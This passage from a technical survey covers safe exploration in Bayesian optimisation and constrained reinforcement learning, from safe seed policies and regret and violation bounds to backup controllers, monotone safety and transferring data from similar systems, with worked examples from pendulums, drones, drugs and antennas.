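If the true function is one more draw from the same distribution, it will rarely leave the band between these bounds. The scenario approach, a theory from control engineering, gives the number of draws required. Suppose the user has a grid of 1,000 inputs and wants 99.9% confidence that the function has at most a 10% chance of leaving the band anywhere. The standard formula requires 21,338 draws. Most of them are redundant, because only 41 candidates touched the edge of the band. A refined method counts these candidates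 and adjusts the number of draws to match. It needed 1,877 draws in total, including a final batch of 674, and gave a tighter band over most of the domain. The calculation uses neither a norm bound nor a Lipschitz constant, and with step-shaped basis functions the method can represent functions that jump.

Tokmak and colleagues tested the method on a real Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to balance a pendulum upright at its end. They tuned two controller gains on a grid of 10,201 pairs. They required the arm to stay within 90 degrees of its central position and the pendulum within 45 degrees of upright. Over 20 trials the algorithm found a controller with much smaller oscillations and violated neither limit.

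The theorem is weaker than this record suggests because it applies to each trial separately. The experiments allowed each trial a 10% risk of being unsafe, and at that rate 20 independent trials would all be safe only 12% of the time. To keep the summed risk of all 20 trials within 10%, the user would have to set the limit for each trial at 0.5%, which requires more draws and probably wider bounds. The clean record is better than the theorem guarantees, perhaps because the bounds were conservative or the pendulum was easy to keep safe.

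The method still assumes that the true function and the candidates come from the same distribution, even after the measurements have come in. Tokmak and colleagues say this is a modelling choice, and they note that their adjusted candidates generally do not follow the distribution that Bayes' rule would give. The guarantee also differs from SafeOpt's, because SafeOpt's theorem covers every function within the norm bound, while the 10% here is an average over functions that the user considers plausible. They leave the question of how well the method handles a wrong distribution for later work. The pendulum run also began from a pair of gains that the researchers already knew to be safe, just as every run of SafeOpt begins from a known safe point.

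## What can be guaranteed when no safe starting point is known

Every method discussed so far starts from a point that its designers already trusted. Without one, no algorithm can guarantee that even its first trial will be safe. It can still limit the harm it does while learning, and the limit depends on the information it has at the start.

### Why the first trial needs a seed

Suppose exactly one of two actions, A and B, is safe, and the learner has no information about which. It then picks A first with the same probability $p$ whichever action is safe. The first trial is safe with probability $p$ if A is the safe action and $1-p$ if B is. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or less. A guarantee has to hold in both cases, so the learner can't guarantee a safe first trial with probability above 1/2. If only one of ten actions is safe, the same reasoning gives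 a limit of 1/10.

A learner can sometimes meet a budget on expected cost without knowing which of two actions is safe. Suppose the safe action costs 0 and the unsafe one costs 1. A learner that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin has an expected cost of 1/2 whichever action is safe, so it meets any budget of at least 1/2. If the budget is smaller and the data don't show which action is safe, no learner can guarantee meeting it.

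Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) point out in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* that, in sequential problems, a learner without a known safe region can't avoid unsafe states and actions in its first episode.

Even if one bad trial would be tolerable, it rarely shows whether an action is safe when measurements are noisy. The general result concerns stochastic bandits, decision problems without states. In each round the learner picks one of several actions and sees a noisy reward and, here, a noisy cost. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Bernasconi and colleagues proved in 2022 that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can both be safe in every round with high probability and have sublinear regret. Sublinear regret means that the average reward per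 round approaches that of the best safe choice.

A seed is necessary for this, but it may not be enough. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) considers a learner that knows the exact safety value of every action in its seed set. If those values cannot show that any action outside the set is safe, the learner can never leave the set and loses at least a fixed amount of reward in every round. The unsafe gap that stopped SafeOpt in the one-dimensional example has the same effect.

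### Regret and violation

Two totals measure how well a learner does over $K$ episodes. The *regret* is the reward it loses by not using the best safe policy $\pi^*$ from the start, where $\pi_k$ is the policy in episode $k$:

$$\text{Reg}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi_k)\big)$$

Many algorithms have regret that grows like $\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes. If the regret is about 100 after 10,000 episodes, it is about 1,000 after a million, so the average loss per episode falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

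The *cumulative violation* adds up how far the policies exceed the cost budget $d$. Researchers calculate it in two ways:

$$V_{\text{net}}(K) = \Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(J_c(\pi_k) - d\big)\Big]_+ \qquad V_{+}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[J_c(\pi_k) - d\big]_+$$

The notation $[x]_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In the net version, an episode below budget cancels one above it. Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, give an example in which the cost alternates between one unit below the limit and one unit above. After 100 episodes the net violation is 0, although half of the episodes broke the constraint. The positive version, which counts only the amounts above the limit, gives 50. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (2022) notes that algorithms with a small net violation can and do switch between very safe but ineffective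 actions and effective but very unsafe ones. Only the positive version makes sense for physical harm because, as Stradi and colleagues object, avoiding one collision does not repair an earlier crash.

### From a known safe policy to a policy that merely exists

In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) worked out what a learner can achieve with different amounts of prior knowledge. They call a policy *strictly safe* if its expected cost $c_0$ is below the budget $d$, and they call the difference $\Delta = d - c_0$ its *slack*. Their setting has $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, and the learner initially doesn't know the rewards, costs or transition probabilities.

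Their first algorithm, OptPess-LP, needs a strictly safe policy $\pi_0$ as its seed. Before each episode it does the following:

1. It estimates the reward, cost and transition probabilities of every action in every state from earlier episodes.
2. It adds a bonus to each estimated reward and a surcharge to each estimated cost. Both shrink as visits accumulate. The surcharge also covers errors in the transition probabilities.
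3. If the surcharged cost of $\pi_0$ is still at or above the midpoint between $c_0$ and $d$, it runs $\pi_0$ again.
4. Otherwise it runs the policy with the highest reward, bonuses included, among all policies whose surcharged cost is within the budget.

With high probability the surcharged cost of a policy is never below its true cost, so every policy that passes the test in step 4 is safe. The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no episode violates the constraint and

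$$\text{Reg}(K) = \tilde{O}\left(\frac{H^3}{\Delta}\sqrt{S^3 A K} + \frac{H^5 S^3 A}{\min(\Delta^2, \Delta)}\right).$$

The symbol $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Earlier algorithms that let violations grow like $\sqrt{K}$ also had regret of order $\sqrt{K}$, so achieving zero violation keeps the same growth rate but multiplies the regret bound by $H/\Delta$ or $\sqrt{S}/\Delta$, depending on which earlier algorithm is compared.

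The second term can be very large. It comes from the period in which the learner only repeats $\pi_0$, which lasts at most on the order of $H^4S^3A/\min(\Delta^2, \Delta)$ episodes. With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and a slack of 1, this is 50 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This is a worst-case bound, but it suggests that the algorithm is not ready to run on a real robot as it stands.

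The second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, does not need a safe policy. It needs only the information that a strictly safe one exists, and its cost $c_0$. It replaces the budget $d$ by a tighter one, $d - \epsilon_k$, where $\epsilon_k$ shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{k}$. It also puts a price on cost, which rises when the estimated cost exceeds the tightened budget and falls when it stays below. The leading term of the regret bound is the same as before. The violation stays below a constant that does not depend on $K$, though it grows as the slack shrinks:

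$$V_{\text{net}}(K) = O\left(C''(H-d) + H^2\sqrt{S^3 A\, C''}\right), \qquad C'' = \tilde{O}\left(\frac{H^4 S^3 A}{\Delta^2}\right)$$

This algorithm underestimates costs at first in order to explore, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it breaks the constraint in early episodes. The bound is on net violation, and the proof depends on the total tightening across all episodes cancelling the accumulated estimation errors. The bound therefore does not limit how many episodes are unsafe.

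Stradi and colleagues closed this gap with algorithms that bound the positive violation. Their setting is also harder, because rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes.

| What the learner knows at the start | Algorithm | Violation, with high probability |
|---|---|---|
| A strictly safe policy and its cost | OptPess-LP; S-OPS from Stradi and colleagues | None in any episode |
| The cost of a strictly safe policy, but not the policy | OptPess-PrimalDual | Net total below a constant |
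| That a strictly safe policy exists | CV-OPS from Stradi and colleagues | Positive total below a constant |
| That a safe policy exists | SV-OPS from Stradi and colleagues | Positive total grows more slowly than the number of episodes |

CV-OPS uses a limited number of episodes, some possibly unsafe, to find a strictly safe policy and estimate its cost. It then passes that policy to S-OPS, which needs a safe policy as its seed.

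Recent work that guarantees zero violation still requires a known safe starting point. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) assumes that a bandit learner knows a strictly safe strategy and its cost. The stated reason is that the learner otherwise has no room to explore in the early rounds. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) extends zero violation to problems with too many states to list, where a linear function of known features describes the system. It also starts from a known safe policy, but runs that policy only a logarithmic number of times.

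### Why little slack means slow learning

The role of slack is easiest to see in a bandit with a known safe action. *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) studies this setting with rewards and costs that are linear in an action's features. The constraint limits the policy's expected cost in each round, so the learner may mix a safe action with an uncertain one.

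Suppose that the safe action costs $c_0$ and that the data show only that another action costs at most $u$, which is above the budget. The learner can play the uncertain action with probability $p$ as long as $p\,u + (1-p)\,c_0 \le d$, so the highest permitted value is

$$p = \frac{d - c_0}{u - c_0}.$$

If the budget is 0.2, the safe action costs 0.1, and the learner knows only that the other action costs at most 1, it may try the other action in one round out of nine. If data later lower the upper bound $u$ on that action's cost to 0.4, the learner may try it in one round out of three. If the safe action instead costs 0.19, the slack is only 0.01 and the first figure falls to one round in 81, and with no slack the learner can't try the other action at all.

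The denominator in the regret bounds comes from the same formula. Suppose the best action has cost exactly $d$ and the learner's upper bound on that cost is $d + e$. The learner may then play it with probability $\Delta/(\Delta+e)$, so it forgoes at most a share $e/\Delta$ of the possible gain. The error $e$ shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{k}$, so the losses over $K$ rounds add up to order $\sqrt{K}/\Delta$. Liu and colleagues mix the best policy with $\pi_0$ in this way in their proof.

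Caution can also undermine the optimism that bandit algorithms usually rely on to explore. Optimism means that the chosen option's estimated reward plus its bonus is at least the best option's true reward, which can fail if the best policy has not yet passed the safety test. Pacchiano and colleagues restore optimism by widening the reward intervals by a factor of $(2+\Delta)/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the slack. This factor is 5 for a slack of 0.5 and 21 for a slack of 0.1. Their regret bound is $\tilde{O}(m\sqrt{T}/\Delta)$ for $T$ rounds and $m$ features.

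A better algorithm can't remove this dependence. Stradi and colleagues prove that the slack must appear in the regret bound of any algorithm whose violation grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of episodes. Shi and colleagues give a similar lower bound for constraints that apply at every step.

Mixing keeps the cost within budget only in expectation, so the learner in the example may still play a harmful action in one round out of nine. If every action has to be safe, the learner needs some known relation between actions, such as a Lipschitz constant.

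The learner does not have to know the baseline's cost in advance. Liu and colleagues run $\pi_0$ repeatedly until its average cost is clearly below the budget, then use the upper end of the confidence interval in place of $c_0$. At worst this halves the slack. They bound the number of extra episodes by about $16\ln(2K/\delta)/(H\Delta^2)$, which looks too low. An episode's total cost can lie between 0 and $H$, so the standard inequality for averages gives a number that grows with $H^2$. Under either bound, halving the slack quadruples the number of episodes. Recordings of $\pi_0$ might supply the estimate instead. But someone still has to know that $\pi_0$ is strictly safe, because the episodes that measure its cost are real.

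If safety means not losing reward relative to a baseline, the baseline itself has no slack. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) aims to keep the total loss relative to a baseline nearly constant, however long the run. If the learner receives feedback only on the action it took, such a guarantee against a fixed baseline action implies linear regret against other actions in the worst case. The paper's algorithm, COMPASS-Hedge, avoids this because it receives feedback on what every action would have earned. A drone team doesn't have that feedback, because it can't observe how controller gains it did not fly would have performed.

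### Learning with no safe start

A learner without a seed set has to find out what is unsafe by encountering it. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, Xiong, Du and Huang (2023) measured the violation at each step. A state $s$ is unsafe if its cost $c(s)$ exceeds a threshold $\xi$, and the step-wise violation is the sum of $[c(s)-\xi]_+$ over all steps, so safe steps can't cancel unsafe ones.

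Their algorithm, SUCBVI, treats every state as safe until the data show otherwise. It records which states have followed each action. It then works backwards from the states that it has found unsafe, to rule out actions that can lead to them. With high probability the violation over $T$ steps is

$$\tilde{O}\big(\sqrt{ST} + S^2AH^2\big).$$

The first term comes from measuring noisy costs. The second comes from actions leading to states that have never followed them before. This can happen at most $S^2AH$ times, and each time can cause violations for the rest of the episode. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode and a million steps in all, the first term is about 3,200 and the second 40,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The average violation per step becomes small over a long run, but for 30 drone flights the bound is too loose to rule out any amount of violation.

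If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least a fixed gap $C_{\text{gap}}$, the learner can recognise each one after a limited number of visits, and $S/C_{\text{gap}}$ replaces $\sqrt{ST}$ in the bound. The total then grows at most logarithmically with $T$. Xiong and colleagues also bound the regret, but their abstract gives $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$ and their theorem gives $\sqrt{H^2SAT}$.

The matching lower bound shows that more caution would not help much. If an algorithm's expected regret is at most $HK/24$ in every problem, its expected violation is of order $\sqrt{ST}$ in at least one. An algorithm can keep its violation below this order in every problem only if it loses a fixed share of the reward in some problems, however long it runs.

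Wei and colleagues obtained a similar result for problems with very many states. Their constraint applies to every action, and they assume only that each state has some safe action, which the learner does not know. With linear costs and $m$ features, the violation is $\tilde{O}(H\sqrt{mK})$, and their lower bound is of order $\sqrt{HK}$. Their algorithm is designed to try risky-looking actions in early episodes. Its penalty on unsafe actions rises over time and never falls, so early mistakes make later episodes safer. This is reasonable in a simulator or with cheap hardware, but not when an early mistake could destroy the robot, because the benefit comes only in later episodes.

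For ordinary CMDPs, *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) guarantees approximate safety in most episodes. For any fixed margin, the share of episodes that exceed the budget by more than that margin goes to zero as the run gets longer.

The number of unsafe trials can even be finite if the learner gets a clear signal of damage. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies a bandit in which an action is unsafe if it has any chance of causing damage. The algorithm drops an action permanently after it first causes damage, so it never drops a safe action. If an unsafe action causes damage with probability $\mu_a$, the learner tries it $1/\mu_a$ times on average before dropping it. Three unsafe actions with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 would account for up to 112 unsafe trials on average, but at most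 three incidents of damage. If some damage is acceptable, one incident no longer proves that an action is unsafe, so the learner needs more incidents and may drop some safe actions by mistake.

### Doing nothing as a seed

In many applications, doing nothing is an obvious candidate for the seed. Stradi and colleagues justify assuming a known safe policy by pointing out that real systems often have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. For example, a program that bids for advertising space can't overspend if it doesn't bid. Not bidding costs nothing, so the slack is the whole budget, which is the best case for the regret bounds.

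Inaction isn't always safe, however. In the spinal cord therapy that Sui and colleagues studied, switching off the stimulation could itself break the constraint.

Doing nothing may also give the learner no information about other actions. For example, observing a patient who takes no medicine doesn't show whether either of two unrelated drugs is harmful. If every action has to be safe, the learner can then never try anything outside its seed set, which is the situation *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* describes. If only the expected cost has to stay within budget, the learner can try an untested action with a small probability, as in the bandit example.

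In a moving system, the safety of an action depends on the state. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle 50 metres ahead, on a road too narrow to steer around it. Its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 40 metres to stop. If the controller does nothing for half a second, the car uses up the spare 10 metres, and after that even full braking can't prevent a collision. Xiong and colleagues call a state *potentially unsafe* if every action carries some risk of leading to an unsafe state, immediately or later. They name autonomous driving as an application in which a safe action may not always exist.

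The seed for such a system must be behaviour that stays safe from the starting state onwards. Shi and colleagues assume a *safe subgraph*, meaning a policy and all the states it can lead to, with known safety values along the way. For the car, this might be a policy that always keeps enough distance to stop. They also assume that the learner is given the set of states that can follow each action, but not their probabilities. Without this information, they argue, no safe algorithm can achieve sublinear regret. The learner may never try the best action if the set for that action wrongly includes an unsafe state, and it may end up in an unsafe state that a set leaves out.

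## What logged data adds to a seed in Bayesian optimisation

In the one-dimensional example, the learner started at $x = 1$, stopped at 3 and never reached the safe inputs between 7 and 10. A logged trial from that region would let the learner use part of the region. The size of that part depends on what the log contains and on whether the learner may still run its own trials.

### Two logged points

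Suppose the log contains one trial at $x = 1$ and one at $x = 9$, and the true safety value is 1 at both. As before, the learner knows that the Lipschitz constant is 1 and uses no Gaussian process.

| What the log records at 1 and 9 | Certified with no new trials | Certified after online trials |
|---|---|---|
| The exact value, 1 | $[0,2]$ and $[8,10]$ | $[0,3]$ and $[7,10]$ |
| A reading of 1 that may be wrong by 0.4 | $[0.4,1.6]$ and $[8.4,9.6]$ | $[0,2.6]$ and $[7.4,10]$ |
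| The label "safe" | The points 1 and 9 | $[0,3]$ and $[7,10]$ |

With exact values, each logged point certifies all inputs within a distance of 1. An online learner needs only two more trials, at 2 and 8, to certify every safe input. An offline learner can't run them, so a third of the safe inputs stay uncertified. If earlier operators had also tested 2 and 8, the log alone would have been enough to certify every safe input. How much an offline learner can certify depends on which inputs the log covers.

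If a reading may be wrong by up to 0.4, the lower bound at each logged point and the certified radius are both 0.6. The last column assumes that new readings are accurate but that the learner still allows for the same error in each. With a statistical model, an online learner could repeat a trial to narrow the interval, but an offline learner can average only the repeats already in the log. Four logged trials at each point, with independent errors, would roughly halve the uncertainty and extend the radius to 0.8.

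A label shows only that $g(1) \ge 0$. The margin could be zero, so the Lipschitz rule certifies nothing around the point, and even ten thousand labelled points would certify nothing between them. An online learner can test 1 and 9 again to measure their margins and then continue as before, for a total of four trials instead of two. An offline learner can't run new trials, so it must get the margins from the log. A drone team that marked each flight only as pass or fail may still be able to recover margins if it kept the raw position data and can compute how close each flight came to an obstacle.

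Logged failures are useful too. A measured value of −1 at $x = 4$ means $g$ can't be positive anywhere from 3 to 5, so the learner doesn't need to waste trials trying to expand past 3. A learner that avoids unsafe trials would never collect this measurement itself.

### Seed sets that determine the whole function

The Lipschitz rule uses a measurement to certify only nearby inputs. A more restrictive model can use measurements in one region to certify inputs in another. Suppose the learner knows that the safety function is quadratic, and the true function is $g(x) = (x-5)^2 - 4$, so inputs are safe up to 3 and from 7 onwards. Three exact measurements at 0, 1 and 2 determine the curve, so the learner can certify $[7,10]$ without testing any input there.

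Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, use this effect in an algorithm called SGP-UCB. It models the reward $f$ and the safety function $g$ as draws from Gaussian processes, requires $g(x) \ge h$, and has two phases:

1. For $T'$ rounds, it picks inputs at random from the seed set and measures their reward and safety.
2. After that, it always tries the input with the highest upper confidence bound on reward, among all inputs whose lower confidence bound on safety is at least $h$.

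The random phase is meant to certify $x^*$, the best input with a true safety value of at least $h + \epsilon$, before the second phase starts. If the standard deviation of $g$ at $x^*$ is at most $\epsilon/(2\beta^{1/2})$, where $\beta^{1/2}$ is the width factor, the lower bound there can't fall below $h$, so $x^*$ is in the safe set.

Whether trials inside the seed set can achieve this depends on the kernel. A kernel corresponds to a list of features $\varphi(x)$, and the functions that it describes are weighted sums of these features. For a quadratic in one variable they are, up to scaling, $1$, $x$ and $x^2$. Let $\lambda_-$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the average of $\varphi(x)\varphi(x)^\top$ over the seed set. The condition is $\lambda_- > 0$, which holds if the seed set contains as many inputs with linearly independent feature vectors as there are features. With high probability,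 once the random phase is long enough, the variance at $x^*$ then satisfies

$$\sigma_g^2(x^*) \le \frac{2\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2 + \lambda_-\,T'},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise. The bound shrinks as $T'$ grows, even if $x^*$ is far from every seed.

A linear safety function with $d$ parameters requires $d$ seeds, and a polynomial of degree $p$ requires $\binom{d+p}{d}$. The squared exponential kernel, a common choice for smooth functions, has infinitely many features. Amani and colleagues approximate it with finitely many, which requires on the order of $(d + \log(T/\epsilon))^d$ seeds for $T$ rounds. The last row of the table omits constants and uses $T = 500$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$.

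| Safety function | Seeds for 2 parameters | Seeds for 6 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 6 |
| Quadratic | 6 | 28 |
| Squared exponential kernel | About 160 | More than 20 million |

In return for this condition, SGP-UCB needs no known Lipschitz constant, and its target $x^*$ may lie outside the set that SafeOpt could reach from the seed. When the kernel has a finite number of features, $d_g$, the regret over $T$ rounds is, with probability at least $1 - 3\delta$,

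$$R_T \le M\,T' + \sqrt{C_1\,T\,\beta_T\,\gamma_T}, \qquad T' = \max\left(\frac{8\sigma^2\beta_T}{\lambda_-\,\epsilon^2},\; \frac{8}{\lambda_-}\ln\frac{d_g}{\delta}\right).$$

Here $M$ bounds the difference in reward between any two inputs, $C_1$ depends on the noise, and $\gamma_T$ is the information term from SafeOpt's theorem, applied to the reward. The term $M\,T'$ accounts for the reward lost in the random phase. This term grows only logarithmically with $T$, so for common kernels the average loss per round goes to zero.

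The random phase can be very long because extrapolation magnifies noise, which the learner has to average out. In the quadratic example, errors of 0.1 in the three measurements can shift the prediction at $x = 8$ by up to 9.7, where the true value is only 5. Amani and colleagues tested the algorithm with $\epsilon = 0.01$ and a noise level of 0.1. With these values, their formula for the squared exponential kernel gives a random phase of more than 70,000 rounds, but each run lasted 500. So they ended the phase once the safe region had stopped growing for 20 rounds, or after 100 rounds at the latest. Ending the phase early doesn't affect safety, which depends only on valid confidence intervals, but the regret bound no longer applies.

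The tests used 100 inputs with two parameters, over 30 random problems. With a large seed set, SGP-UCB had lower regret than SafeOpt-MC and StageOpt, a variant of SafeOpt that finishes expanding the safe set before it optimises. StageOpt did comparatively well with a medium-sized set, and SGP-UCB did poorly with a small one. The theory would require more seeds than the problem had inputs, so the theorem doesn't guarantee even the good results.

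The random phase tests only inputs already known to be safe, so a log of measurements at those inputs could replace it. The proof assumes random draws only to bound an eigenvalue, which a team could compute directly from its log. A year of flights with almost identical gains would give an eigenvalue near zero, and another year of the same would hardly help.

The larger risk is that the learner assumes the wrong model. In the original one-dimensional example, $g$ equals 1 at 0, 1 and 2. A learner that assumed $g$ was quadratic would fit the constant 1 to these three values and certify the whole unsafe gap as safe.

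### Crossing a gap with a backup controller

If the log has no data from the far side of a gap and no such model is credible, the learner may still be able to cross the gap by stopping a bad trial in time. SafeOpt treats a trial as a single event, in which the learner picks the parameters and then sees the result. But a robot's trial takes several seconds, and a computer can monitor the robot's state throughout. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses this monitoring to test parameters that may be unsafe.

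GoSafe's safe set contains pairs, each made up of controller parameters $a$ and a starting state $x_0$. The safety value $g(a, x_0)$ is the lowest value that the constraint reaches at any time during the run. A pair enters the safe set if it is close enough to a pair with a sufficient margin, with one Lipschitz constant for the parameters and another for the state. At each iteration, the algorithm takes the first of these steps that is still useful:

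1. It runs SafeOpt from the robot's normal starting state.
2. It tests other starting states that it can already show to be safe. This reveals from which states each controller can keep the robot safe.
3. It tries parameters from anywhere in the search range, starting from a state in the safe set. If the robot reaches the border of the safe set, GoSafe switches to a controller that it has shown to be safe from there.

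In the one-dimensional example, such a learner could try $x = 9$ without any logged data. It could also try $x = 5$, and the backup controller would take over before the robot violated the constraint. When a trial reveals a new safe region, the algorithm returns to the earlier steps and explores it. Baumann and colleagues derived conditions under which GoSafe finds the global optimum while avoiding failures with high probability, and tested it on a real Furuta pendulum.

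GoSafe still needs a safe seed, a norm bound and Lipschitz constants. It also assumes that the starting state and the parameters determine the run, and that the system can measure the state and intervene quickly enough. These assumptions suit a robot arm or a pendulum better than a drug, because a doctor can't withdraw a dose once it has started to act.

Searching over states as well as parameters makes the search much larger. With 10,000 pairs of gains, a four-dimensional state with 20 values per dimension gives 1.6 billion combinations. Sukhija and colleagues developed GoSafeOpt for systems with more state variables. It needs no separate search over starting states, because every state along a safe run is itself a safe start for the same controller.

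### Monotone safety and a cautious setting

Some systems become safer when one setting is lowered, such as the dose of a drug or the speed of a machine. Losalka and Scarlett (2024), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, split each input into this safety variable $s$, between 0 and 1, and all other settings $x$. The function $g(s,x)$ now measures harm, such as toxicity, and must stay at or below a limit $h$. They assume that $g$ increases with $s$ and that $s = 0$ is safe for every $x$.

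These two assumptions remove the problem of gaps, because the safe values of $s$ for each $x$ form a single interval that starts at 0. The learner can therefore reach every safe input by raising $s$ from a known safe point. The seed set has one member for every $x$, but nobody has to test each one if there are good reasons to trust the most cautious setting.

Their algorithm, M-SafeOpt, drops any $x$ that could not be the best choice even under the most optimistic estimates. It raises $s$ only where a higher value might improve the reward. It then tests the most uncertain of the remaining candidates. The regret after $T$ rounds is

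$$R_T = O\left(\Big(1 + \frac{L_f}{L'_g}\Big)\Big(\beta^g_T\sqrt{T\gamma^g_T} + \beta^f_T\sqrt{T\gamma^f_T}\Big)\right).$$

$L_f$ is the fastest rate at which the reward can grow with $s$, and $L'_g$ is the slowest rate at which harm grows with $s$. For each function, $\beta$ is the width factor and $\gamma$ is the information term. $L'_g$ matters because the learner has to find the value of $s$ at which harm reaches the limit. If harm grows by only 0.1 per unit of $s$, an error of 0.02 in measured harm leaves an uncertainty of 0.2 in $s$, a fifth of the range. The user must know $L_f$, $L'_g$ and norm bounds for both functions.

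In a simulated trial of two drugs, toxicity rose with both doses, while effectiveness peaked at a medium dose. M-SafeOpt tested no unsafe combination, and its average regret fell over 80 rounds. SafeOpt-MC kept testing poor combinations near the safe boundary. This difference matters in medicine because every test is a patient's treatment. The toxicity formula was designed to be monotone, so the simulation could not test what happens when two drugs interact in a way that breaks monotonicity.

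Losalka and Scarlett consider SGP-UCB suitable only for kernels that have finitely many features or are extremely smooth, because it expands the safe set in one step, from the seeds to everything else. M-SafeOpt expands the safe set gradually and doesn't have this restriction.

Monotonicity also makes safety labels more useful. A log might record that 40 milligrams was safe without giving a toxicity measurement. If toxicity never falls as the dose rises, every smaller dose is also safe, provided all other conditions are the same. An offline learner could use this directly, even though the Lipschitz rule would certify only the 40-milligram dose.

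### Learning the prior from earlier tasks

Old data can also help choose the model. A Gaussian process needs a variance and a length-scale, which sets how far apart two inputs can be and still have similar values. A length-scale that is too long can lead to violations, while one that is too short wastes trials. *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues, 2022) introduces SaMBO, a method that learns the model from data on earlier tasks, such as previous tuning sessions with the same robot under different conditions.

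SaMBO builds on an earlier method, F-PACOH, which trains neural networks to produce the mean and kernel of a Gaussian process from the old data sets. During training, F-PACOH also pulls this Gaussian process towards a simple one with a squared exponential kernel, so that the model reverts to that kernel where data are scarce. The squared exponential kernel's length-scale and variance are therefore critical for safety, and SaMBO chooses them in a calibration step.

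For each candidate pair, this step measures two properties of the confidence intervals on the old tasks. *Calibration* is the fraction of intervals that contain the measured value, which should be at least the stated confidence level. *Sharpness* is how narrow the intervals are. SaMBO looks for the sharpest intervals that are still calibrated. A longer length-scale or a smaller variance generally makes the intervals narrower, so if one pair fails the calibration test, pairs with both a longer length-scale and a smaller variance should fail too. The search uses this to skip most candidates.

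Rothfuss and colleagues tested the learned models on benchmark functions and on the controller of a high-precision motion system. With these models, existing safe methods needed significantly fewer trials and remained safe. SaMBO changes how quickly the safe set can grow, but the new search still has to start from one.

Like Berkenkamp and colleagues, engineers who use SaMBO fix the kernel before the first trial, but they don't have to guess the length-scale. They must instead assume that the new task resembles the old ones, for instance that all the tasks are independent draws from the same random process.

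The number of old tasks limits how well anyone can check whether the intervals will hold on a new one. Thousands of measurements from one session still describe only one safety function. If the intervals held throughout ten independent tasks, the failure rate on new tasks could still be as high as 26% at a 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% at the same confidence level would take 299 such tasks without a failure. Sessions from earlier safe searches also contain few or no measurements in unsafe regions, where it is most important to detect a sudden drop in safety.

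### Borrowing data from a similar system

The learner can also treat measurements from another system as direct evidence about its own. *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (Li, Duennbier and colleagues, 2024) models both systems with a joint Gaussian process. In its experiments, data from a related system let the learner explore separate safe regions without a seed in each and learn its own system's behaviour from fewer trials. The data from the other system may include unsafe inputs, for example if they come from a simulation.

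A simple case shows how similar the two systems must be. Suppose both safety functions have a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their values at the same input have a correlation of $\rho$. If the old system's value is exactly $v$, the new system's value has a predicted mean of $\rho v$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. With a width factor of 2, the input counts as safe if

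$$\rho\,v \ge 2\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

For $v = 1$ the correlation must be at least 0.89, and for $v = 2$ at least 0.71. More measurements of the old system at that input would not reduce the remaining uncertainty, because it comes from the difference between the systems.

The learner also needs the value of $\rho$. It can estimate this only from inputs where it has data from both systems, which at first lie near the seed, and it then assumes that the same correlation holds across the gap. *Towards safe multi-task Bayesian optimization* (Lübsen, Hespe and Eichler, 2024) combines a real system with a simplified physical model that is much easier to evaluate. Its method learns the similarity between the two during the optimisation, so the first safety decisions depend on an uncertain estimate of that similarity.

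Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026), in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, apply the idea to mobile networks. An operator installing a new antenna wants to adjust its vertical tilt for the best data rate without leaving too many users with a weak signal. Other antennas have already been through this process. The algorithm, CoSBO, proceeds as follows:

1. It compares the new antenna with the others on a different setting, the horizontal width of the beam, for which it already has estimates for all of them.
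2. It selects the antenna with the highest correlation and takes ten of its data points for tilt.
3. It adds these points to the new antenna's model, with less confidence if the correlation is lower.
4. It runs SafeOpt-MC, starting from a tilt that is known to be safe.

In one example, the borrowed points created three separate safe regions, and the algorithm explored all of them. The simulations covered 15 network scenarios with 10 starting points each. For tilt, CoSBO reached the best value about seven iterations sooner than SafeOpt-MC, which would save about a week in a real network if each evaluation took a day. For beam width, the two algorithms performed similarly, although CoSBO was slightly ahead early on. In a test that deliberately used the least similar antennas (average correlations of 0.15 for tilt and 0.39 for beam width), CoSBO did about as well as SafeOpt-MC.

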